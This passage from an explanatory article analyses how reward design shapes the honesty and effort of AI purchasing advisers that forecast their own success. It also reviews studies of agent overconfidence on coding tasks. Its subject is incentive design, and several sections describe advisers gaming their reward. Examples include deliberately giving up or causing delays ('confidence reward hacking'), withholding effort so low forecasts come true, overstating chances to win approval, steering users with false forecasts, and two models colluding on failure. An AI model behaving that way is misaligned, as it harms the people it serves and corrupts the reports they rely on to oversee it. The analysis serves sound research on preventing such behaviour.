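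Oesterheld and Conitzer explain this more intuitively by showing that every rule that rewards both the best recommendation and an honest forecast amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Under the RLCR reward, an adviser that forecasts q in effect pays a total of q² for 2q shares, each worth 1 if the order is on time. The price per share rises as the adviser buys more, reaching q at a forecast of q. An adviser that puts the chance of on-time arrival at 80% values each share at 0.80, so it buys until the price reaches 0.80. It then earns more if the order arrives on time.

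#### The trouble with the log score

The same construction fails with the log score. Suppose an adviser gets 1 for a success, plus its log score. For an order with even odds, it expects 0.5 from the success and −0.693 from the log score, a total of −0.193. It gets 0 if it arranges a certain failure and forecasts 0%. The adviser therefore does better by arranging failure whenever the order's chance of success is below about 65%.

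The adviser can prefer the worse supplier even when both might deliver on time. Suppose one supplier has a 25% chance of being on time and another has a 10% chance. An honest adviser's expected reward is −0.31 for recommending the first and −0.23 for recommending the second, so it recommends the second. The log score penalizes uncertainty so heavily that the adviser accepts a lower chance of success to reduce it.

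A bigger bonus for success reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. Damani and colleagues show that the bonus must be at least as large as the extra penalty a forecast incurs when the event happens compared with when it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty for a forecast of q is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. Under the log score, it is 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, and it grows without limit as forecasts approach zero. A company using the log score can set a minimum forecast. Tan and colleagues trained a model with a bonus weighted about 5.3 times as heavily as the log score, enough for every forecast above roughly 0.5%, and the model stayed about as accurate as one trained only to be right.

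#### Forecasts of causes

The theorem covers only a forecast of success. A company that also asks its adviser for the probability of each cause of lateness, such as a port closure, might want to reward those figures too. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can give the right incentive for the recommendation and also a strict incentive for honesty about anything beyond the expected value of the recommended action.

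Suppose supplier X is on time 80% of the time and the port causes all its late orders, while supplier Y is on time 81% of the time and its late orders divide evenly among four causes. The company gives the adviser a reward of 1 for an on-time order, minus a Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all five possible results. An honest adviser expects a reward of 0.480 from X and 0.475 from Y. It therefore recommends X, even though Y is on time more often, because the cause of X's delays is easier to predict.

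The company can still collect the probabilities of the causes and use them as evidence when it judges an excuse, as long as the adviser's reward doesn't depend on them. But then the adviser has no incentive to estimate them carefully. The company could instead get them from a second model that plays no part in the recommendation, and reward that model with an ordinary proper score.

### Training models on the combined reward

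The theorem describes what an ideal learner would do. To test a real model, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, to give an answer, a written analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They compared it with the same model trained only to answer correctly.

One set of training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from two passages. The researchers removed one or both key passages from two-thirds of the 20,000 questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other set was 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure *expected calibration error*, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. A model that is always 90% sure and right 60% of the time has an error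 of 0.30.

| Test questions | Accuracy, trained for correctness | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, trained for correctness | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, after HotpotQA training | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five unfamiliar sets, after mathematics training | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

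On familiar questions, the model became much better calibrated and lost almost no accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, its calibration error was about half that of the model trained only for correctness, but an average gap of 0.21 between stated probability and accuracy is still large. An adviser that said 80% and was right 59% of the time would fail about twice as often as it forecast, and could blame all those failures on bad luck. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often still high.

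Calibration error does not measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues measured this separately. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer, the model trained for correctness was no better than chance at giving the right one more confidence. The RLCR model gave the right one more confidence 69% of the time on HotpotQA and 68% on the unfamiliar questions.

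The reward accounts for most of the improvement. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

They also tried applying the Brier score only to the text containing the analysis and the confidence, so that the score could not influence the answer. The model kept its accuracy, at 62.0%, and had a calibration error of 0.08, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This approach might be adequate for a company that can't change how its adviser learns to make recommendations, but the combined reward is better.

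In another test, the results depended on real chance, as deliveries do. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. With the Brier-based reward, it predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. When the log score replaced the Brier score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right.

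Later work has had less impressive results with the same reward. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on problems that included harder competition questions. RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.22 but also lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8%. With a version of Llama-8B, accuracy fell from 59.5% to 52.1%, and the calibration error fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. The theorem guarantees that accuracy and calibration do not conflict in the best possible policy, but training may stop well short of that policy. Lee and Lee got somewhat better figures by having the model state a second confidence during its reasoning and including it in the reward.

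Training leaves some error in the forecasts, and a designer may care whether they are too high or too low. The Brier score penalizes a forecast 10 points too high as much as one 10 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed proper rules that penalize one kind of error more than the other, and the models' forecasts mostly shifted in the expected direction. A rule that favors low forecasts has little benefit for checking claims of bad luck. An adviser that could deliver 80% of orders on time but states 70% could allow ten avoidable failures in every hundred orders and still match its forecast. The model trained with the rule that most favored low forecasts also did badly on one set of mathematics problems, where it got 33% of the easiest group right, compared with 51% under the RLCR reward.

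### When the adviser can still affect the result

The purchasing adviser can still affect the result after it has stated its 80%, because it sends the documents, answers the supplier's questions and chases the carrier, and it can do these things well or badly. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) notes that the usual theory of proper scoring rules assumes forecasters have no such influence, just as a weather forecaster can't make it rain.

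The company can choose how much a success is worth by changing the reward to wY − (q − Y)². RLCR sets the *result weight* w to 1. Changing w doesn't change which forecast is best, because wY doesn't depend on the forecast. After forecasting q, the adviser gets w − (1 − q)² if the order is on time and −q² if it is late, so success is worth w − 1 + 2q more than failure. The table gives this difference for three weights.

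| Forecast already made | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | −0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

At a weight of 1, an adviser that has forecast an 80% chance of on-time delivery has four times as much to gain from delivering on time as one that has forecast 20%. A low forecast therefore gives an adviser an excuse in advance for a late delivery and reduces what it loses by not trying.

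#### A forecast that comes true because the adviser stops trying

Suppose a supplier delivers on time 30% of the time if left alone, and 80% of the time if the adviser spends several hours checking documents and chasing the carrier. The adviser's reward also includes a deduction for time and computing, which is 0.6 for those hours.

With w = 1, if the adviser forecasts 80% and does the work, its expected reward is 0.8² − 0.6 = 0.04, after subtracting 0.6 for effort. If it forecasts 30% and does nothing, its expected reward is 0.3² = 0.09, so it does nothing. It won't change its mind after forecasting 30%. Success is then worth only 0.6 more than failure, so raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points would add 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 subtracted for effort.

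The adviser honestly forecasts a 30% chance that each order will arrive on time, and about 30 of 100 such orders would. An evaluator comparing the forecasts with the results would find perfect calibration and no sign that the adviser could have delivered 80 on time.

With w = 2, the adviser now does the work, because forecasting 80% and doing the work brings 0.84, while forecasting 30% and doing nothing brings 0.39. It would do the work even after forecasting 30%, because the extra 50 percentage points would be worth 0.8.

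#### When failure pays

With a weight below 1, the adviser can gain by causing a delay, as well as having too little reason to make an effort. If w is 0.5 and the adviser has forecast a 20% chance of an on-time order, it gets −0.14 if the order is on time and −0.04 if it is late. If the supplier then turns out to be more reliable than expected, the adviser would gain by holding up the paperwork.

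Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) describe the same danger in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A market on whether a company will release a product successfully may give an employee a reason to sabotage the release. They work out which proper scoring rules never reward a forecaster for harming the person who asked for the forecast.

A low weight also distorts the choice the adviser makes before forecasting. An honest adviser's expected reward is p² + (w − 1)p. With w = 0.5, an order with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.04, while a deliberate failure with a forecast of 0% has a reward of 0. Deliberate failure has the higher expected reward whenever the order's chance of success is below 50%.

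Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking* and tested it with a reward equivalent to w = 0.5. The table shows how often their 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly on a version of HotpotQA with some passages missing.

| Questions | Trained for correctness | w = 1 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

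Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, where the model had the least chance of being right and so the most to gain by giving up. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. It gave up on nearly every problem in one set of mathematics problems but was almost as accurate as before on another, so a reward that permits hacking doesn't always lead to it.

The log score gives similarly mixed results. Combined with a bonus of 1 for success, it made Tan and colleagues' model far less accurate on HotpotQA with missing passages, where accuracy on easy questions fell from 62.7% to 20.2%. Damani and colleagues had trained a larger model with the same combination, and its accuracy fell only to 59.5%, with no sign of deliberate failure. They suggest that model size and the mix of questions both matter. Their test questions also came with both key passages, which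 would make it difficult to detect a model that gives up mainly on hard questions. One good test result therefore doesn't prove that a flawed reward is safe.

#### Setting the result weight

For an honest adviser, the expected reward changes at a rate of w − 1 + 2p as the chance of success, p, increases. After the adviser has forecast q, success is worth w − 1 + 2q. Neither expression is negative if w is at least 1, so the adviser then never gains by choosing a worse supplier or by spoiling an order later.

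With a weight of exactly 1, an adviser that has forecast 0% gets nothing whether the order arrives or not. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents that use a search tool and worried that this overlap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers would make learning unstable. They tried a smaller Brier penalty, equivalent to w = 3, and also designed a reward that gives any correct answer at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0. Agents trained with this second reward were about as accurate as agents trained mainly for correctness. Among all the agents they trained for calibration, the largest drop in calibration error was 68%.

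Xuan and colleagues' second reward has separate coefficients for the confidence scores of right and wrong answers, and a designer who copies it should keep them equal. With both set to 1, the reward is the same as the formula above with w = 2. If the coefficient for wrong answers is twice the one for right answers, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule, and an adviser that believes it has an 80% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 67%.

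How far the weight w should exceed 1 depends on the work the company wants done. If an effort costs the adviser c and raises the chance of success by d, it is worthwhile for the adviser after any forecast when w is greater than 1 + c/d. For the supplier that needs chasing, this threshold is 1 + 0.6/0.5 = 2.2. The company should count only effort it would want to pay for. Weitzman similarly recommends that Soviet bonuses reflect the real value of extra output and the real cost of a shortfall. With a very large weight, chance results account for most of the variation in the reward during training, so the adviser probably needs more examples to learn how its forecasts affect the reward.

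The same principle applies when the company asks for a number of days instead of a probability. Under a squared-error penalty, an adviser that forecast 10 days and could finish in 7 would lose 9 points by finishing early and none by waiting until day 10. Bacon and colleagues show that a worker that is otherwise indifferent will always make its best effort only if delay never improves its score, whatever the forecast. If no job can take more than 30 days, deducting an extra 60 points for each day the job takes is enough to ensure this. The deduction doesn't affect which forecast is best, for the same reason that wY doesn't.

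This is still needed when one model makes the forecast and another does the work. In Bacon and colleagues' setting, a manager forecasts how long a job will take and a worker carries it out. If the company scores them carelessly, they can do better together by agreeing on a long forecast and having the worker slow down to match it. The scoring must therefore ensure that neither the worker's score nor their joint score ever improves with delay. For the purchasing company, suppose the forecasting model is penalized by its Brier score and the other model earns w for each success. Their combined reward is again wY − (q − Y)², so if w is below 1, the two models could gain by agreeing to forecast that an order will fail and then making sure it does.

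## When the forecast decides whether the advice is followed

A manager who reads "80%" will probably place the order, and one who reads "40%" will probably look for another supplier. The company scores the forecast only after it has influenced that decision. If the adviser benefits from the order, it has a reason to overstate the probability, even under a proper scoring rule.

An AI adviser can easily have such a stake. Its developer may have trained it with a reward for recommendations that users accepted, or the company may keep whichever adviser's recommendations its staff accept most often. Suppose acceptance is worth as much to the adviser as a 0.04 improvement in its Brier score, and the manager orders from a supplier whenever the forecast chance of on-time delivery is at least 50%. If the adviser believes the chance is 35% but states 50%, its expected penalty rises by 0.15², or 0.0225,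 which is less than the 0.04 it gains from acceptance. The manager then orders from a supplier that will probably be late.

Blame has the opposite effect, because it makes low forecasts safer for the adviser. An adviser may face both pressures, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Paying an expert who has a stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, by Craig Boutilier, analyzes this problem with the example of a mayor planning a ceremony. The mayor will rent a banquet hall if the chance of rain is too high and will otherwise hold the ceremony in the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to forecast rain.

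Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the mayor's decision is worth to the forecaster. If a booking at the hall is worth $100 to the forecaster, the mayor deducts $100 whenever the ceremony goes there. The forecaster then gains nothing by changing the mayor's mind, so only the score influences the forecast. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy has this form. The forecaster doesn't need to know how much rain would change the mayor's mind, as long as the mayor promises to make the deduction.

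The forecaster may refuse to take part. Someone who expects the mayor to choose the hall anyway can say nothing and keep the whole $100. The mayor can prevent this by paying more, in the worst case by the full value of the stake. An employer can require the forecast instead.

The mayor also has to know how big the stake is. If the deduction is slightly wrong, the forecaster has a slight reason to lie, and that matters under the Brier score because it penalizes small lies so little. Suppose a company deducts 0.03 for a stake that is really 0.04. The remaining 0.01 is enough to offset the expected penalty for overstating the probability by up to 10 percentage points. The damage is limited, because the forecaster gains from such a lie only near the probability at which the decision changes, where the decision maker has little to lose by choosing wrongly.

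### Raising the bar for approval

A company that buys a finished adviser usually can't deduct anything from the adviser's rewards, because the developer has already fixed them in training. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) therefore keeps the score unchanged and looks for the best rule for approving forecasts. Its main case is an AI agent that asks for permission to act without human review. The agent receives a proper score for its forecast whether or not the user approves, and it also benefits from approval.

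Suppose the company gains on average from an order if its chance of arriving on time is above 50%, and loses if it is below 50%. Approval is still worth 0.04 to the adviser. If the manager approves every forecast of at least 50%, suppliers with a true chance as low as 30% can be approved, because overstating by 20 points adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the adviser's expected penalty, which approval offsets.

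The company can solve this by approving only forecasts of 70% or more:

| Chance the adviser believes | Extra penalty for stating 70% | What the adviser states | Does the manager order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.090 | 40% | No |
| 49% | 0.044 | 49% | No |
| 51% | 0.036 | 70% | Yes |
| 60% | 0.010 | 70% | Yes |
| 80% | Not needed | 80% | Yes |

Under the Brier score, the right bar is the break-even chance plus the square root of the stake, here 0.5 + √0.04 = 0.7. An adviser whose supplier has a chance below 50% would lose more than 0.04 in expected score by stating 70%, so it tells the truth and the manager refuses. If the chance is between 50% and 70%, the adviser loses less than 0.04, so it states 70%. The manager therefore approves exactly the orders that an honest forecast would have justified, and doesn't need to know how common good suppliers are. The bar is different for other scores,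 and would be about 64% for the log score with a stake of 0.04 on that score's scale.

#### Why the best rule makes forecasts false

Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no approval rule can both select the right orders and keep the forecasts honest. The only rules that keep this adviser honest are those that don't use the forecast.

Suppose the manager instead approves each order at random, with a probability equal to the forecast. The adviser then overstates every chance by 2 points (except very near 100%), and the manager can correct for this by subtracting 2. But the rule selects suppliers badly, because one with a 30% chance gets its order 32% of the time, and one with an 80% chance misses out 18% of the time.

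Any rule in which the chance of approval rises in a straight line with the forecast can let in bad suppliers. To keep them all out, a rule must give forecasts below 50% no chance of approval, since an adviser with a bad supplier would take any chance on offer. But a straight line that is zero up to 50% is zero everywhere, so it approves nobody. The best rule therefore has to bend or jump, and the bend or jump leads advisers with many different beliefs to state the same forecast.

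The rule also works without a sudden jump at 70%. In this example, the chance of approval can climb steadily from zero at 60% to certainty at 70%, and the selection is still perfect. Advisers with suppliers between 50% and 70% all state 70%. A slightly gentler climb causes only slight losses.

#### Getting the stake wrong

The company has to estimate how much the adviser gains from approval, which depends on training that the company may know little about. If the gain is 0.09, a bar of 70% lets in suppliers with chances as low as 40%. If the gain is 0.01, the same bar turns away suppliers the company would have wanted, with chances between 50% and 60%.

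No bar works if the stake is above 0.25, because even a forecast of 100% then carries too small a penalty to deter an adviser with a 50% supplier. The company can reduce the adviser's expected gain by approving only a random selection of the 100% forecasts. With a stake of 0.5, it would have to refuse half of them and so lose half of its good orders. Lovén and Tarkoma also consider only a single decision. They suggest that an adviser dealing repeatedly with the same company might be more honest if the company could withdraw its permission to act, but they do not analyze this case.

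### What "I said 70%" means after a failure

Under the raised bar, an adviser that forecasts exactly 70% can believe the probability is anywhere from 50% to 70%. If those beliefs are evenly spread, the average is 60%, and about 40 of every 100 such orders will arrive late instead of the 30 that the forecasts imply. An evaluator who takes the forecasts literally will conclude that the adviser was overconfident, even though every one of those orders was worth placing.

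The stated probability is also misleading for a single order. After a late delivery, the adviser can say it gave a 70% chance of on-time delivery and that three in ten such orders are late, when its real estimate was 50%.

The overstatement doesn't harm the manager, who only needed to know whether to order, but it does harm other people who use the number. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads a triage score, and people who average forecasts together or use them to set a premium. An evaluator checking a claim of bad luck has the same problem, because the check depends on the adviser having stated the probability it believed.

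Detecting overstatement from results alone takes a long record. The number of results needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement, so it is on the order of 100 for an overstatement of 10 percentage points and 2,500 for 2 points. The evaluator may notice sooner by looking at the forecasts themselves, because many will be at exactly 70% and hardly any between 50% and 70%. The evaluator can tell from this pattern that the adviser is overstating, but not which orders had a 50% chance and which had 70%.

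A developer can reduce the problem by giving accuracy more weight in training. If that cuts the stake from 0.04 to 0.01, the company can lower its approval threshold to 60%. It will approve the same orders as before, and no forecast will be more than 10 percentage points too high.

A company that wants the forecast mainly for the later check could also record the adviser's probability but hide it from the manager until after the delivery date. A high probability would then not help a supplier get approved. The adviser might still recommend too many weak suppliers, but it would have no reason to overstate their chances in the record. But the manager would have to decide without seeing the forecast.

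### Forecasts for options that nobody takes

Lovén and Tarkoma's agent receives a score even when the user says no. In purchasing, an order that nobody places is neither on time nor late, so there is nothing to score. This can reverse the adviser's incentives. Suppose the company applies the Brier score only to orders it places, and approval is worth 0.04 to the adviser. An adviser that honestly gives a supplier a 90% chance of delivering on time expects a penalty of 0.09 if the manager orders, which outweighs the value of approval. A refusal carries no penalty, so the adviser does better by giving a forecast low enough to be refused. Approval would benefit an honest adviser only if the supplier's chance was above about 96%.

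Missing results can also hide bad advice. Suppose a company needs a part by Friday. The adviser gives supplier X a 30% chance of delivering in time and supplier Y a 20% chance, so it recommends X. The part arrives on Monday. The delay fits the forecast, so a claim of bad luck looks reasonable. But if Y had a 70% chance, the recommendation was bad, and the company won't discover this however many times it orders from X.

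#### Steering the choice

An adviser may expect a better score from a false forecast if it steers the user away from an option. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. One option has a 50% chance of success, another has 25%, and the user takes whichever looks better. If the expert forecasts both honestly, the user takes the 50% option and the expert's expected log score is −0.69. If the expert falsely gives that option a 20% chance but forecasts the other honestly, the user takes the 25% option. The expected score then rises to −0.56, because that option's result is easier to predict. The false forecast can't be checked against a result, because the user never tries the 50% option.

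Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. If the user always takes the best-looking option, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the expert will reveal which option is best. Their result doesn't apply to the reward that adds a bonus for success, because that reward treats success and failure differently.

Paying experts for improving on earlier forecasts can still reward a false forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Earlier forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't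 changed. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar. The expert then collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast, although the company has made the worse investment.

#### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a user who wants honest forecasts for every option generally has to leave the choice partly to chance. Every option needs some chance of being chosen, however small, and the user has to divide each forecast's score by the chance that its option would be chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions only if the assistant might mark any of them and the questions less likely to be marked count for more.

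Suppose the company orders from the better-looking supplier 95% of the time and from the other 5% of the time. If an adviser states 20% for a supplier with a 70% chance, the lie adds 0.5², or 0.25, to its expected Brier penalty whenever the company tries that supplier. The company multiplies the penalty by 20 but applies it only one time in 20, so the lie adds 0.25 to the expected penalty overall, as much as if the company had scored the forecast every time.

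Random choice means the company sometimes orders from a supplier it believes is worse. If the honest forecasts are 70% and 20%, this adds 2.5 late deliveries per 100 orders. The company could try the worse supplier only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply those scores by 100, and a few orders would dominate the adviser's record. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a really bad option at random, and that training a model with very small probabilities takes very large amounts of data. A manufacturer can choose at random for a few bracket orders, but not when deciding where to build a factory.

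#### Asking only for the best option

The company can avoid choosing at random if it only needs a forecast for the option the adviser recommends. Chen and colleagues suggest offering an expert a percentage of the profit and asking which option to take. The share schemes that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, including the reward Y − (q − Y)², also elicit an honest forecast for that option. The adviser therefore recommends the supplier with the 70% chance and states 70%.

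These rules can elicit the best option and its expected value, but not trustworthy forecasts for the rejected options. The evaluator still can't tell from the record whether Y was better than X, or whether the adviser carelessly overlooked a third supplier with a 90% chance. The company has given the adviser a good reason to look for the best supplier, but it has no proof that the adviser found it.

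The reward also needs an adjustment if the manager can decide not to order at all. Suppose the adviser gets zero when there is no order, and the manager orders whenever the forecast is at least 50%. An adviser whose supplier has a 30% chance of success can state 50% and expect 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05, which is more than the zero it would get by stating 30%. Every adviser whose supplier has a chance between 25% and 50% will overstate in the same way, because the bonus for success gives it an incentive to get the order placed.

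In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, the shares pay according to the value the user gets, including the value of not ordering. The company breaks even at a 50% chance of success, so not ordering is worth half as much as a success. An adviser that forecasts 50% in effect pays 0.25 for one share. Without an order, that share is worth 0.5, so the adviser should receive 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 whenever the manager doesn't order. With this payment, an adviser gains from an order only if the supplier's chance is above 50%, and it has no reason to lie about any supplier.

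The company can also safely reward forecasts of facts that it learns before it chooses, such as whether a supplier will confirm that the part is in stock. The adviser's recommendation can't make those facts easier to predict. This lets the company reward the adviser for some of the information about causes that it otherwise couldn't.

Hudson points out that share schemes require users to put a value on every outcome, which is easy for a late delivery but much harder for most decisions. An outcome may also change what users value or how honestly they can report it. The reward would then no longer measure what they originally wanted.

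### Forecasts that change the result

The manager's response can also affect an order that the company has already placed. After reading a forecast of 40%, the manager may call the supplier every day, which makes the forecast too low. Or the manager may give up on the order and leave the supplier's questions unanswered, which helps make the forecast come true.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The paper gives a formula for the true chance of a run after each forecast, and the table adds the forecaster's expected Brier score.

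| Published chance of a run | True chance once customers have read it | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are self-fulfilling. A forecaster that always published 90% in such cases would be perfectly calibrated, and nine banks in ten would suffer a run. It could truthfully say that it had predicted the runs, but if it had published 10%, only one bank in ten would have suffered one. The Brier score is 0.090 for both forecasts, so it doesn't reward choosing 10% over 90%.

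A forecaster gets the best expected score by publishing 100%, although that forecast raises the true chance only to 95%, because a nearly certain result is easy to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the true chance once people have read it. For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows that the forecast has only limited influence can choose a scoring rule that makes the mismatch as small as desired. This is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. In their simple simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

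The company can avoid this effect by hiding the number, as before. If the manager needs it, the adviser can give a separate forecast for each response, such as 80% if someone telephones the supplier every day and 60% if nobody does. The manager's response can no longer make either forecast wrong. But the manager will respond in only one way, so only one of the forecasts can be scored, and the adviser can again use the other to steer the choice.

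### Making forecasters compete

To prevent steering, Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each against the others. With two forecasters, both forecast every option, and the company takes the option that looks best. Each forecaster's reward is its own proper score minus the other's. Steering the company towards a predictable option raises both scores by the same amount, so neither gains from it.

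In Othman and Sandholm's example, the expert gained by reporting a 20% chance for an option whose true chance was 50%. Suppose a second forecaster honestly reports 50%, and the company believes the more favorable forecast for each option. The company then takes the 50% option despite the lie. The liar expects a log score of −0.92 and the honest forecaster −0.69, so the liar loses by 0.22. If both had told the same lie, the company would have taken the other option and each would have received zero. Either forecaster could have gained 0.22 by telling the truth instead.

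Believing the more favorable forecast doesn't reward exaggeration. If one forecaster exaggerates how good a poor option is and the company takes it, the other can get a higher reward by having forecast it honestly. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the company takes the best option and has honest forecasts for it. Forecasters have no reason to lie about the rejected options, but they have only a weak reason to be accurate about them. In a small simulated environment, training models on this competitive reward made their forecasts more accurate and improved the user's decisions. The training could also remove manipulative behavior that the models had already learned.

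The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which no real adviser does, and that the company sticks to its rule when the forecasters disagree. A manager who sees forecasts of 50% and 20% may be reluctant to ignore the lower one. Averaging the two forecasts also works for most ordinary preferences, but with three or more forecasters it can fail, because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others.

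Hudson's model also doesn't include a forecaster that gains when its advice is accepted. If one vendor supplies both advisers and earns a fee on every order, both have a reason to overstate the chance of success. Having them compete on accuracy removes only the incentive created by the scoring, so the incentive from the fee remains.

Competition also changes how much luck affects the adviser's reward. If both forecasters say 80%, each receives zero whether the order arrives on time or a storm delays it, so neither has a reason to blame the storm. But two copies of the same model would also receive zero on every order if they shared the mistaken belief that a poor supplier has an 80% chance of delivering on time. The company would discover the mistake only by comparing the forecasts with the deliveries.

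## Finding out whether an AI adviser can forecast its own success

Even a perfect reward can't make forecasts useful if the adviser can't predict how its work will turn out. Most research on how well AI agents predict their own success uses programming tasks, because automatic tests can check whether the work succeeded. The agents usually predicted far more successes than they achieved, and many could barely identify which tasks they would fail.

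### Forecasts before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test. The researchers gave 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult software problems, to agents running on three models. A separate agent on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. Beforehand, it could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. Afterwards, it could see the finished change to the code, and in one version it had to look for faults in that change before giving a number.

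| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for faults first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Brier score of the forecasts before the work | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score for always stating the completion rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

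Before the work, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts implied about 30 failures in 100 tasks, but it failed 65. If an adviser with this record blamed every failure on bad luck, its forecasts would account for fewer than half of them. More seriously, the last two rows (the final one is derived from the completion rates) show that someone who knew only each model's overall success rate, and stated it for every task, would have forecast more accurately than all three models.

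The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For forecasts made before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. These estimates are rough because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude, so neither model was clearly better than guessing.

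Seeing the finished work didn't help the models judge whether it had succeeded. AUROC was slightly lower afterwards for all three models, though the differences are well within the margin of error. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance beforehand because it would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. Its estimate rose to 82% after it saw a plausible-looking change, but the change failed. Estimates made during the work mostly fell as it went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

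The average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points when the agents looked for faults first. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad work, so they separated the two no better than before. Gemini's fell by 18 points for bad work and 5 for good, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but the sample is too small to be sure of this difference. A purchasing company could try having its adviser look for faults in a draft recommendation before giving a probability.

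A second opinion from another vendor's model may add little. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A separate copy made the estimates, so they aren't quite an adviser's forecasts of its own work. The copy had not learned whatever an adviser might learn from drawing up a plan, and it had nothing to gain from giving a high number. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives some reason to think the copy was at no great disadvantage. In tests of tendencies such as flattery, frontier models' predictions of their own behavior matched the behavior of smaller models about as well as their own. Those tests did not cover success at long tasks.

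### Does experience help?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models that keep failing lower their forecasts. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that it could complete about half of them. The model gained $1 for each accepted contract it completed and lost $1 for each one it failed, and it could see its earlier results.

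Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing. After nine contracts, every model still forecast success more than half the time. Their decisions made sense given their forecasts, so the inflated forecasts cost them money.

The same researchers asked ten models to re-estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 longer software tasks. All ten were overconfident, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that did better on the tasks were generally no better at forecasting which tasks they would complete.

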